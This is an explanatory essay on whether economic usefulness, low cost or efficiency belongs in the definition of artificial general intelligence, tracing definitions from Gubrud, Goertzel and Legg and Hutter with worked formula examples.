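# Should economic usefulness or low cost be part of the definition of artificial general intelligence?

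## What is in dispute, and the conditions to keep apart

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines it roughly this way and adds that definitions vary. They differ on how skilled the system has to be, whether it needs a body, and whether economic criteria matter. Some definitions are based only on what the system can do, while others also consider whether the tasks are paid work, whether the machine does them for less than a person would charge, or whether profits and growth have followed.

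A hypothetical system can do any desk job, such as keeping accounts, drafting contracts, fixing software or planning a clinical trial, as well and as fast as a competent person, but it costs 10,000 dollars an hour to run. Over a working year of 2,000 hours, it would cost 20 million dollars to produce what an employee on an ordinary salary could. Is this system an AGI?

AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, asked whether a machine that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year is "human-level", or whether it has to be "human-priced", and found that common usage allows both readings. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, argued that people regularly confuse human-level AI at any price with human-level AI at human cost, often imagining a single event because they lack separate words for the two. She wrote that the first could plausibly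 arrive years before the second and should be much less exciting economically.

There is also a small practical example of a system that could do a task at a price few people would pay routinely. When OpenAI previewed its model o3, it did far better than its predecessors on ARC-AGI, a test made of coloured-grid puzzles. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, each puzzle cost about $30 in an efficient mode and about $3,000 in a less efficient one. Those figures are early, and success on a puzzle test doesn't show that a model could do every desk job.

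### The capability definition and three economic conditions

A *capability definition* defines AGI by what a system can do across cognitive tasks and sets no condition on price or use. *A Definition of AGI*, a proposal from a large group of researchers, is a clear example. It requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and takes its list of abilities from a psychological model of human cognition. The 10,000-dollar system passes, or very nearly passes, such a test. It might fall short because a machine could do every desk job and still lack some mental ability that no employer pays for.

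The *usefulness condition* concerns that gap. It requires the tasks that count to be economically valuable, that is, paid work. OpenAI's charter has the best-known version, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The condition narrows the list of tasks but does not by itself set a price, though people often read one into it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) describes a family of economic definitions that require the machine to do most valuable work "more cheaply" than people, and puts the charter in that family. But the charter's sentence does not mention cost, and the same paper lists cost among the things the sentence leaves open. So the system in the case can meet the usefulness condition while losing money on every hour it works.

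The *cost condition* requires a system to do the work for no more money than a human would cost. Expert surveys on AI progress include a strict form of this condition in their definition of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). In the wording AI Impacts quotes, HLMI is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than ...".

A machine can also be cheap without being very competent. A speaker in the Canadian parliamentary record on openparliament.ca warned that less competent machines might displace competent people, because AI need not do a job better if it does it much more cheaply. The cost condition therefore makes sense only as an addition to some capability requirement.

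Under an *effects condition*, a particular change must actually have happened in the economy. METR mentions two examples, 100 billion dollars in profits and 10 percent growth in world output. At 10,000 dollars an hour, the system would probably meet neither, because few employers would replace workers with it. The outcome depends on what buyers would use it for, though. Its owner might make large profits without replacing any workers, by finding a few problems in finance or drug discovery where an hour of competent work is worth far more than 10,000 dollars.

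*Efficiency* is performance relative to the resources a system uses, such as data, computation, energy and time. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), Joscha Bach, a pioneer of AGI research, says that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the whole internet and use vast computing power on the simplest query. This is a complaint about efficiency, and it would stand even if chips and electricity were free. A system's price depends on the resources it uses, but also on what those resources cost at the time and on the seller's margin. If the company in the case halved its margin, its system would become cheaper but no more efficient.

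| Test | What it asks | The 10,000-dollar-an-hour system |
|---|---|---|
| Capability definition | Can it do the range of cognitive tasks people can do? | Passes, if desk jobs cover the range well enough |
| Usefulness condition | Can it do the cognitive tasks that people are paid for? | Passes |
| Cost condition | Does it do them for no more than a human costs? | Fails by a wide margin |
| Effects condition | Have profits, growth or replaced jobs followed? | Probably fails; depends on buyers |
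| Efficiency | How much does it achieve per unit of data, computation, energy and time? | Open; the price alone cannot settle it |

*Feasibility*, whether a machine could do a job, is separate from *adoption*, whether employers use one to do it. The HLMI surveys include the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind researchers would similarly leave deployment out of the definition, because legal, ethical or safety concerns can keep a capable system out of use.

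Sources differ on whether feasibility includes cost. The surveys treat "more cheaply" as part of what is feasible, whereas *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) separates the tasks AGI could in principle perform from the tasks firms hand over after considering cost, profit and friction. Two people can both say "feasible" and still disagree about the 10,000-dollar system, so it is better to state the cost condition separately.

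The one-time cost of *training* a model is also distinct from the *inference cost* of running it on a task. The 10,000 dollars is all inference cost. A developer could spend billions on training and still undercut human wages if it spread that expense over enough hours of use.

Reports that AI costs more than staff can blur the difference between the cost of developing a model and the cost of using it. In April 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Talent over tokens* quoted Bryan Catanzaro, an Nvidia vice president, as saying that his team's computing costs were "far beyond" those of its employees. But his team builds AI models, and much of that bill may well be for developing them, so it is little evidence of whether using a finished model costs more than employing an accountant.

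### Four standards for judging a definition

None of this yet shows which definition is better. In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed criteria for replacing a concept already in use with a more exact one. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful for science, and as simple as the other three allow. The AI researcher Pei Wang quotes this list in full in A General Theory of Intelligence's *Working Definition*, and in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) he turned it into four criteria for defining AI. Chen (2026) used Carnap's list to compare six definitions of intelligence. The argument about AGI and money calls for slightly different criteria: fidelity to usage, tracking what people care about, measurability, and stability. The first and third are close to Carnap's similarity and exactness. The second widens his fruitfulness from science to practical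 concerns.

Fidelity is the condition that a definition pick out what people have meant by the term. Carnap required little of it (he allowed "considerable differences"), but a definition that ignores usage altogether defines a different concept. Usage of "AGI" has changed over time. According to Science News, the idea at first covered any human task, including making coffee and fixing a car, then shrank to what a person could do at a computer, and more recently to the economically valuable part of that. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, computer scientist Melanie Mitchell attributes the first narrowing to machines' continued difficulty with handling objects. Anyone who appeals to what "AGI" means therefore has to say whose usage they mean and from what period.

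A definition should also track what people care about, and the two readings of "human-level" suit different concerns. According to AI Impacts, human-level AI at any cost is relevant to how people will react to it and whether it would use illicit means to acquire resources. Human-level AI at human prices is relevant to job replacement, very fast growth, and lawful AI development speeding up into an intelligence explosion (a runaway process in which AI improves AI). A security agency would therefore have good reason to watch the 10,000-dollar system closely, while a bookkeeper could ignore it until the price came down.

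"What people care about" covers several things, and picking one is partly a choice of values. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) makes this point about OpenAI's charter, which it describes as perhaps the most explicit of the definitions about the values behind it. Aguilera Briones makes a related point about the purpose of a definition. Someone who wants a definition to trigger protective action early should accept some false alarms, while someone who wants it to settle a public claim should not, so the two may reasonably want different definitions.

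A definition is measurable if competent judges could agree on the result of applying it. Profit is the easiest criterion to measure, since accountants already measure it. "Most economically valuable work" is much harder. Aguilera Briones calls the measurement "enormous and contested" and notes that feasibility is hard to establish without deploying the system. Comparing costs is fairly easy for one task when both costs are known, but much harder for a whole economy. Capability definitions depend on the choice of tests, which carries a risk psychologists have known about for a century. In 1923 Edwin Boring defended the new intelligence tests by defining intelligence as whatever the tests test. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, from Notes from the Circus, quotes this line and comments that the tests could be scored but nobody could say what they scored.

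The last standard, stability, is that the verdict should change only when the system does. If chip prices collapsed overnight, the 10,000-dollar system might cost 10 dollars an hour while still running the same program and giving the same answers. The cost condition would then make it the first AGI, although its status under a capability definition would not change. If wages later fell far enough, it would no longer meet the cost condition. Notes from the Circus makes the same objection with a human example: a translator does not become less intelligent when machine translation lowers her rates.

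This is a serious objection to putting price in the definition, but it assumes that "AGI" names a trait of the system, as "intelligent" does, which not everyone accepts. 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) concedes that general intelligence may be a poor scientific concept, but argues that AGI still makes sense as a kind of product, like a word processor. On that view, AGI is a machine that does enough tasks well enough that people use it instead of hiring someone. The overnight price collapse really would then be the arrival of AGI, because it would make the machine a substitute for hiring. The disagreement is then about what kind of thing "AGI" should name, and a better test of the machine would not resolve it.

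The standards can also conflict. A General Theory of Intelligence says that a compromise is "very often" needed, since a more exact definition of an everyday word usually departs further from its ordinary meaning. A profit threshold is an extreme case. It is easy to check, but, as Notes from the Circus remarks, a firm could earn 100 billion dollars from a product that nobody would call a mind. A capability definition that leaves out price classifies a system consistently, but may be of little use to someone who wants to know whether their job is safe.

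### Why the choice has consequences

The definition of AGI has mattered in contracts and could matter in regulation. OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft reportedly treated AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Mitchell told Scientific American that variable definitions could change how governments' AI policies apply, and Wang said in the same article that no regulation could fit all the definitions at once.

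Forecasts are easy to misread for the same reason. A survey date for HLMI forecasts when machines will be both better and cheaper than workers, so the first system that can do the work at any price may arrive years earlier. Trends in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete may mislead in the opposite direction. Ord objects in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that people extrapolate these trends without asking what it costs to complete the tasks. Redwood Research disputes how much this matters, and finds that the trend barely slows with spending capped at a fraction of human cost. If that is right, systems like the 10,000-dollar one may be rarer than the philosophical argument suggests, at least for the kind of software tasks those trends measure.

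Company claims show the problem most plainly. According to Planned Obsolescence, people were already arguing at the start of 2026 over whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition. In September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence.

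## Gubrud and Goertzel: the first definitions

The term "AGI" has two original sources. The first is a 1997 paper about war and nanotechnology, and the second is the work of a small group of AI researchers who chose the same name a few years later, apparently without having seen that paper. The two sources differ on whether usefulness is part of the definition, and neither includes low cost.

### Gubrud's 1997 definition

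Mark Gubrud, in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), warned that molecular nanotechnology and "artificial general intelligence" could upset the balance between well-armed rivals. Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed building of objects molecule by molecule with machines that copy themselves. Gubrud was in the University of Maryland's physics department and was writing for a nanotechnology conference, so AI was a secondary topic. He feared that a fully automated arms industry could expand so fast that each side would feel pressure to start first.

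AI mattered to this argument because Gubrud thought people limit how much a country can produce and how hard it can fight. They get tired, make mistakes and resist senseless wars. Computers had already taken over many kinds of work, but Gubrud wrote that "a general replacement for the human brain" had always been missing.

Gubrud's definition covers systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. He cares whether such systems can replace human brains in work like running a mine, flying an aeroplane, analysing intelligence or planning a battle. They don't have to resemble the brain or be conscious, and they can lack any competence that their application does not require.

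The part about operations is a kind of usefulness condition. It excludes mental abilities that no factory or army has a use for, much as OpenAI's charter excludes abilities that nobody pays for. But Gubrud's tasks are not the same as paid work. They include a conscript's watch duty regardless of pay, but probably not a novelist's work, even if it sells well. His "essentially any" is also a stricter requirement than the charter's "most". Gubrud requires only that the systems be usable, not that anyone actually use them.

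Gubrud's definition has no condition on price. "Usable" could imply one, since the owner of a mine would hardly call a manager who costs 10,000 dollars an hour usable, but I doubt Gubrud meant it that way.

 

Later in the paper, Gubrud compares the cost of computers and brains, citing the roboticist Hans Moravec's forecast that computers would equal and then surpass brains "on a per-cost basis" within a few decades. So he considered cost but left it out of his definition. The military setting also supports a definition without cost, because a general staff at war might pay 10,000 dollars an hour for competent battle planning.

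Gubrud also expected nanotechnology, and advanced AI even more, to end wage labour and global markets as the organising principles of the world system. That effect would be far larger than any profit threshold, but it is a prediction and not part of his definition, so a machine that met the definition would still be an AGI if it were kept in a bunker and had no effect on anyone's wages.

### The name comes back, as a contrast with narrow AI

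The AI researcher Ben Goertzel says he did the most to spread the term, though he did not invent it. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), he recounts that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too controversial and emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, a 2013 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, Goertzel said that the name lacked "a certain pizazz" but was the best suggestion he got. He learned of Gubrud's paper only later.

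*Origin of the Term AGI* (2019) summarises the account of Peter Voss, another researcher in the same circle. Voss recalls that he, Goertzel and Legg chose the term together, when they could find only about a dozen others working towards the original goal of AI. The accounts differ over who should get credit for the term, but this does not affect its meaning.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using the name "strong AI", but Goertzel objected to it for two reasons. He thought its opposite, "weak AI", was needlessly insulting to the people who built systems like the chess computer Deep Blue. "Strong AI" also had a fixed meaning in philosophy, where John Searle had used it for the claim that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General intelligence", by contrast, recalled the *g* factor, the common element that psychologists find behind people's scores on different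 mental tests.

Money did play a part in the founding of the field, as research funding, but it was not part of the definition of AGI. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that a main goal of his early community-building was to make it easier to attract money or volunteers for his own projects.

That definition appeared in print in the finished book, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007). Goertzel and Pennachin apply the name, "loosely speaking", to systems that have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, can handle many kinds of complex problem in many settings, and can learn to deal with problems unknown to them when they were built. The introductory chapter also describes a program with "its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". The 10,000-dollar system could do every desk job on instruction and still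 not meet this definition, because it would lack self-direction.

The editors used "general" to exclude "narrow AI", meaning programs for specific tasks. The preface's examples are playing chess, diagnosing diseases and driving cars. People earn a living from diagnosis and driving, so the editors clearly did not think that doing valuable work was enough for AGI. They write that none of the projects in their own book had been "terribly successful yet, in AGI terms", although several had shown practical value in specialised domains. They also deny that the General Problem Solver, an early program that broke puzzles into smaller ones, solved really general problems, because it did no learning.

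Voss's chapter in the same book, also available from The Kurzweil Library as *Essentials of general intelligence*, treats the ability to acquire and improve skills, rather than the possession of many skills, as the mark of general intelligence. He applies the concept to animal-like ability as well as human intelligence. A machine could therefore be generally intelligent in Voss's sense without being able to do any job.

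OpenAI's charter excludes any single narrow program, since none does *most* valuable work, but a collection of them might qualify. *What is AGI?*, an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines combining many of the best narrow programs into one "Kludge AI". It denies that the result would be generally intelligent, because it might be unable to handle arbitrary new problems or carry learning from one domain to another. The Kludge AI it describes is terrible at most tasks, but if the collection grew to include a separate program for every existing occupation, it would satisfy the charter, at least until enough new occupations appeared. It still would not satisfy Goertzel and Pennachin's definition, because it could not learn a job that its makers had not foreseen.

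### Complex goals, coffee and a university degree

Goertzel also has a much shorter definition of intelligence, "Achieving complex goals in complex environments". *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), which Legg compiled with Marcus Hutter, lists it. The goals and environments can be of any sort, so winning a game or proving a theorem counts as much as preparing a tax return. Wang and Goertzel give a similarly broad definition in the *Introduction* to a later volume on the foundations of AGI, describing intelligence as a general-purpose capability that includes generalising to fundamentally new areas.

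In the version that MIRI quotes, Goertzel adds an efficiency condition, "using limited computational resources". This would exclude a machine that solved every problem by searching through all possible answers for longer than the age of the universe.

Since "complex" is vague, Goertzel also proposed practical tests. In the coffee test, which he published with colleagues in 2012, a robot has to go into an average American house and work out how to make coffee, including finding the machine and the coffee. In the robot college student test, a robot has to enrol at a university, take classes the same way human students do, and get its degree.

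Neither test has an economic condition. The robot passes when it graduates, whether or not anyone would hire it, and Goertzel sets no limit on the cost of its education. The tests also set no limit on computing resources, so they omit the qualification in his own definition. In one respect they are harder than most economic definitions, because both require a body. The 10,000-dollar system, which does only desk work, could not make the coffee. MIRI preferred a different test, which requires machines to be able to do economically important jobs. It was therefore already unsettled whether to define AGI by general ability or by paid work when the term was still a specialist one.

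### The two formulas

Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, turned the short definition into mathematics. He started from the Legg-Hutter measure, which adds up an agent's expected rewards over all computable environments and gives simpler environments more weight. Goertzel wanted something closer to the intelligence of people and practical AI systems, which are partly general and partly specialised for the goals and surroundings they actually have. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, restates the formulas, which use these symbols:

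| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent: a rule that takes the history so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action |
| μ | An environment, which responds to actions with observations and rewards |
| g | A goal: a function that assigns a reward to a finite history |
| ν(μ) | The probability, or weight, of environment μ |
| γ(g, μ) | The weight of goal g in environment μ |
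| T and n | A stretch of time, and its length in steps |
| τ(g, μ, n) | 1 if it makes sense to judge goal g in environment μ over n steps, otherwise 0 |
| V(π, μ, g, T) | The total reward the agent can expect over T when it pursues g in μ |
| Q | The computational resources the agent uses, as a single positive number |
| η(Q) | The probability that the agent uses Q units while pursuing g in μ over T |

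The *pragmatic general intelligence* of an agent is

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · τ(g, μ, n) · V(π, μ, g, T)

where the sum runs over all environments, goals and stretches of time. In words, it is how well the agent can be expected to do, averaged over the situations and goals that matter, with each goal judged over a sensible period. Someone has to choose ν and γ, and the score depends on that choice.

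The *efficient* version brings in resources:

Πeff(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · τ(g, μ, n) · V(π, μ, g, T) · η(Q) / Q

Here the sum also runs over the possible values of Q. If an agent always uses the same amount, this divides its performance by that amount.

The two measures can rank agents differently. For example, a world might have two environments, one for keeping accounts (weight 0.6) and one for planning delivery routes (weight 0.4), each with one goal and one sensible period, so that γ and τ are both 1. Agent A does better than agent B at both tasks but uses five times the resources.

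| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, accounts | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Expected reward, routes | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Resources used on either task (Q) | 10 | 2 |
| Π | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86 | 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.56 |
| Πeff | 0.86 ÷ 10 = 0.086 | 0.56 ÷ 2 = 0.28 |

A is more intelligent on the pragmatic measure, and B is more than three times as intelligent on the efficient one.

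Suppose A runs on old chips at one cent per unit of resources, while B's owner has a monopoly and charges a dollar per unit. A task then costs 10 cents with A and 2 dollars with B, but B is still the more efficient agent. Neither score would change if B's owner made it free or if bookkeepers' wages doubled, because the formula contains no prices or wages.

Money could enter the definition through Q, because Goertzel combines memory, time and energy into a single number for simplicity, and this requires an exchange rate between, say, a gigabyte and a joule. Market prices would be an obvious choice and would make Q something like a computing bill. Goertzel does not use them, and even if he did, Q would not impose a cost condition, because the formula does not compare the bill with what a human would charge.

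The efficient measure also can't define AGI by itself. Suppose an agent C earns a reward of only 0.01 on each task but uses only 0.01 units of resources. Its Π is 0.01, but its Πeff is 1, far higher than that of A or B. Dividing by resources favours tiny, nearly useless programs unless a separate condition sets a minimum level of ability. Goertzel mentions an alternative to a single ratio, which is to treat low use of time, memory and energy as separate objectives to balance against success at other goals.

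Neither formula measures generality directly, so the 2010 paper adds a measure that does, which expresses the contrast between narrow and general AI mathematically. For each combination of environment, goal and period, Goertzel takes the agent's success per unit of resources and weights it by how much that combination matters. He then uses entropy to measure how evenly the total is spread across the combinations. Entropy is zero when the whole total comes from one combination, so a program that succeeds only at chess scores zero, however well it plays and however much money it earns. An agent whose weighted success is split equally among four combinations scores 2 bits, even if it is mediocre in all of them.

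A usefulness condition would be easy to add to any of these measures. If γ gave weight only to goals people pay for, Π would measure ability at paid work, but Goertzel leaves the weights open. His formulas cover only skill at achieving goals, and he considers intelligence as a whole too open-ended for any single number.

### The human level, and the conditions in the early sources

The formulas contain no human benchmark either. Goertzel and Pennachin had already rejected "Human-Level Intelligence" as a name for the field because human abilities vary so much from task to task that the phrase is hard to apply to a machine that doesn't work like a person. Goertzel held much the same view in September 2026, when he told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". He and the other pioneers had always expected machines to surpass that level.

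Goertzel calls human ability an arbitrary reference point, which is a problem for anyone who wants to add a cost condition to his concept. A condition such as "no more than a human would charge" makes sense only once a machine can do what the human does, so it depends on that reference point. A defender can answer that human ability may still be important, even if it is an arbitrary point on a scale of possible minds, because it is where employers can start to choose between a person and a machine.

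Goertzel distinguishes usefulness from general intelligence in his comments on GPT-6 Astra. He told Musser that the model did nothing he couldn't do himself, but did it faster, which let him get more done. He still found that it lacked a creative spark.

Usefulness is the only economic condition in these early definitions, and it appears only in Gubrud's, which counts planning a battle as useful work. Goertzel adds efficiency, but none of the definitions requires a machine to cost less than a worker's wage, make a profit or eliminate jobs. Gubrud's definition is therefore evidence that usefulness was part of the original meaning of "AGI", but neither man made low cost part of it. Gubrud's definition came first, but Goertzel has the better claim to be the source of today's usage, since his book and the conferences that followed it gave a research field its name.

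## Legg and Hutter's measure, and Shane Legg's use of "AGI"

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, now part of Google. Before that, he and Marcus Hutter developed a mathematical measure of intelligence, which Goertzel later adapted and divided by resources. The measure gives every possible machine a score but sets no threshold for AGI. Legg's own statements over the years are better evidence of what he counts as AGI.

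### From a sentence to a formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would apply to dogs, robots and chatbots as well as to people. They started from ten psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and looked for what they had in common. In most of them, an individual succeeds at some goal in surroundings it does not fully know. Legg and Hutter condensed this into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An article in the magazine The World of Intelligence (2005) had already quoted a nearly identical version.

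One of the psychologists defines intelligence as the capacity "to profit by experience", and Legg and Hutter themselves use "profit" to mean success, not money.

The mathematical version uses agents, environments and rewards, a set-up Goertzel later adopted. Each reward is a number between 0 and 1 and stands in for the goal. Legg and Hutter could not assume that every agent understands instructions, so they guide agents with rewards, as a trainer guides a dog with treats.

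Their example is a game with two 50-cent coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps both coins if the guess is right. Exactly one head comes up half the time, so a player who always guesses "one" earns an average of 50 cents a round. The reward here is money, but a dog treat would work just as well. The player receives the money for winning the game, and the amount is unrelated to the cost of hiring the player.

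The measure has to count reward over an agent's whole future, which makes it hard to compare quick and slow learners. Suppose one agent soon finds a way to earn 0.9 a round, while another spends 80 rounds exploring at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 every time. After 100 rounds the first leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by about 936 to 900. To avoid picking a deadline, Legg and Hutter admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so how much early success counts depends on the environment. The expected total reward of agent π in environment μ, written V(π, μ), is therefore between 0 and 1.

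Legg and Hutter's "wide range" includes every such environment whose behaviour a computer program could describe, including behaviour that depends on chance. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter chose the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. Because they consider this preference part of being intelligent, they give simpler environments more weight, so that agents with this preference do better on average.

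They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A typical random string of the same length has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can produce it. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so environment μ has weight 2^(−K(μ)).

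The universal intelligence of an agent is the weighted sum of its expected rewards:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the environments.

### Three environments and two agents

A small example with two programs shows how the formula works. The "learner" picks up simple patterns quickly, and the "bookkeeper" keeps accounts perfectly but can do almost nothing else. The complexities and rewards are invented, and real environments would be far more complex.

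| Environment | K | Weight | Learner's expected reward | Bookkeeper's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press two buttons alternately | 2 | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Find the more generous of two slot machines | 3 | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Keep a firm's accounts | 6 | 1/64 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The learner scores 0.2 + 0.075 + 0.003 = 0.278. The bookkeeper scores 0.025 + 0.0125 + 0.0156 = 0.053, less than a fifth as much, although it is perfect at the accounts, the only task here that anyone would pay for. A usefulness condition that counted only the accounts would reverse the ranking, with the bookkeeper scoring 1.0 and the learner 0.2.

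As with Goertzel's formulas, prices and wages don't affect the scores. Both would stay the same if the learner cost $10,000 an hour to run and the bookkeeper cost one cent an hour. Legg and Hutter's formula also has no term for computing power or thinking time. The agent and the environment take turns, so an agent that needs a week for each move scores the same as one that makes the same moves instantly.

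Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very basic program that records which actions have earned reward after each observation and usually repeats the best one. The basic program ranks higher because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment, while Deep Blue can only play chess.

Real jobs would probably count for even less than the accounts do in the example. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), which proposes a different way to compare agents, objects that an agent's score depends almost completely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. An environment of 100 bits has a weight of less than one in 10^30. A full description of an accountant's work would surely take more than 100 bits, so an agent could fail at it entirely and lose almost none of its score.

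Legg and Hutter still expect a machine with a very high score to have "many potential uses". They argue that it must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. This is plausible, since a machine that can learn any simple regularity already has some of what it needs to learn a job. But their definition doesn't include usefulness, which is only a likely result of high intelligence.

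The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter concede that K depends on which basic computer (the "reference machine") runs the programs, and that changing this computer can reverse the ranking of two agents. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, as long as the reference machine is simple.

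As in Goertzel's version, someone could add a usefulness condition by changing the weights. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write that one could limit the tasks to those of "current and future human interest" or give such tasks more weight, although a strict limit would invalidate many of the theory's mathematical guarantees. Neither change would make paid work a requirement, because people are interested in many things that nobody pays for, such as settling a family quarrel or learning a card game.

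### Why they left out resources

Legg and Hutter knew that other researchers had included speed or limited resources in their definitions of intelligence. Their survey, *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, lists eighteen definitions by AI researchers, and five of them do so. Ray Kurzweil describes intelligence as the ability "to use optimally limited resources – including time – to achieve goals". Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum require the agent to find an adequate solution "rapidly". Allen Newell and Herbert Simon mention limits of speed and complexity, David Poole mentions finite computation, and Pei Wang requires the system to adapt "with insufficient knowledge and resources".

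A few psychologists in the same survey include value in their definitions. Howard Gardner defines an intelligence as an ability to solve problems or create products that a culture values, and George Stoddard's list of criteria includes "economy" and "social value". Neither is referring to a market, since a culture can value a hymn that earns its composer nothing, and Stoddard's "economy" probably means economy of effort. None of the seventy or so definitions in the survey mentions a wage or a price.

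In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter reject resource limits in definitions of intelligence as "either superfluous, or wrong". If every possible machine has limited resources anyway, stating the limit adds nothing to the definition. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computing, the condition would deny that the resulting machines were intelligent, which they find odd. They suggest that the definitions by Kurzweil, Poole, and Newell and Simon may be merely superfluous. Wang notes in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that they use his own definition as their example of a wrong one.

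This argument works against a definition that only says resources are limited. It is weaker against a definition that requires an agent to use *few* resources, because two machines that both obey the laws of physics can still differ a thousandfold in how much computing they need. Legg and Hutter argue separately against the second kind of definition, writing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. A measure that divides performance by resources, as Goertzel's efficient version does, would give the rat the higher score.

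The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an unimaginably large table. Many people feel that such a machine would have no intelligence. Legg and Hutter answer that if it succeeded across a wide range of environments, they "simply do not care" whether it used a clever algorithm or an absurdly inefficient one.

By contrast, Steve Omohundro's *What is intelligence?* (2011) defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems "using limited resources", because many tasks that seem to need intelligence become easy with unlimited computation. A chess program with unlimited time, for example, could try every possible game and would not need to judge which moves were promising. The rat example suggests that using fewer resources does not make an agent more intelligent, while the table example suggests that success may stop being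 evidence of intelligence beyond some amount of brute force. One could accept both points by setting a generous upper limit on resources and ignoring differences below it.

Legg and Hutter call getting the most intelligence from each unit of computation a key goal of AI research, which treats efficiency as a second quantity to measure alongside intelligence. Their formula also favours one kind of efficiency, the ability to learn from few observations, because an agent that learns slowly misses rewards.

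They do not discuss price, but the argument about the rat applies to it at least as well. Being cheaper to employ would not make a rat with human abilities more intelligent than an equally able human.

### An ideal agent that nobody can run

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical design that Hutter had published earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the greatest expected future reward across all of them.

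Unlike the 10,000-dollar system, which is only expensive, AIXI can't be run on any computer at any price, because it needs the Kolmogorov complexity of each environment, and no program can calculate that in general. Confirming that a program is the shortest one that prints a given string requires knowing which of the shorter programs eventually finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide this. Legg and Hutter add that even if Kolmogorov complexity were computable, calculating the expected rewards accurately would be infeasible in practice.

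One objection is that such an ideal does little to help anyone build a machine. Genewein and colleagues largely agree, writing that this theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and that brute-force approximations of AIXI would need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains in intelligence. The definition leaves out computing power, yet computing power is the main constraint on every attempt to approach the ideal. This is a good reason to study efficiency, but it doesn't show that the definition is wrong. Physicists likewise measure temperature from absolute zero, although no refrigerator can reach it.

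A more damaging objection is that nobody can calculate an ordinary agent's exact score either, because the same uncomputable K appears in the weights. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can get closer to the true value without settling on it. They accept that this makes a practical test hard to build.

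Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity of any kind, although nobody can check for every regularity. If they defined randomness by a fixed set of tests, someone could build a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. The comparison is a good defence of the measure as a definition. It also suggests that if AGI were defined by a list of benchmarks, a system could pass them all without being generally intelligent. But it does not make the measure easier to apply, and two competent judges who disagreed about a system could not settle the matter by computing Υ.

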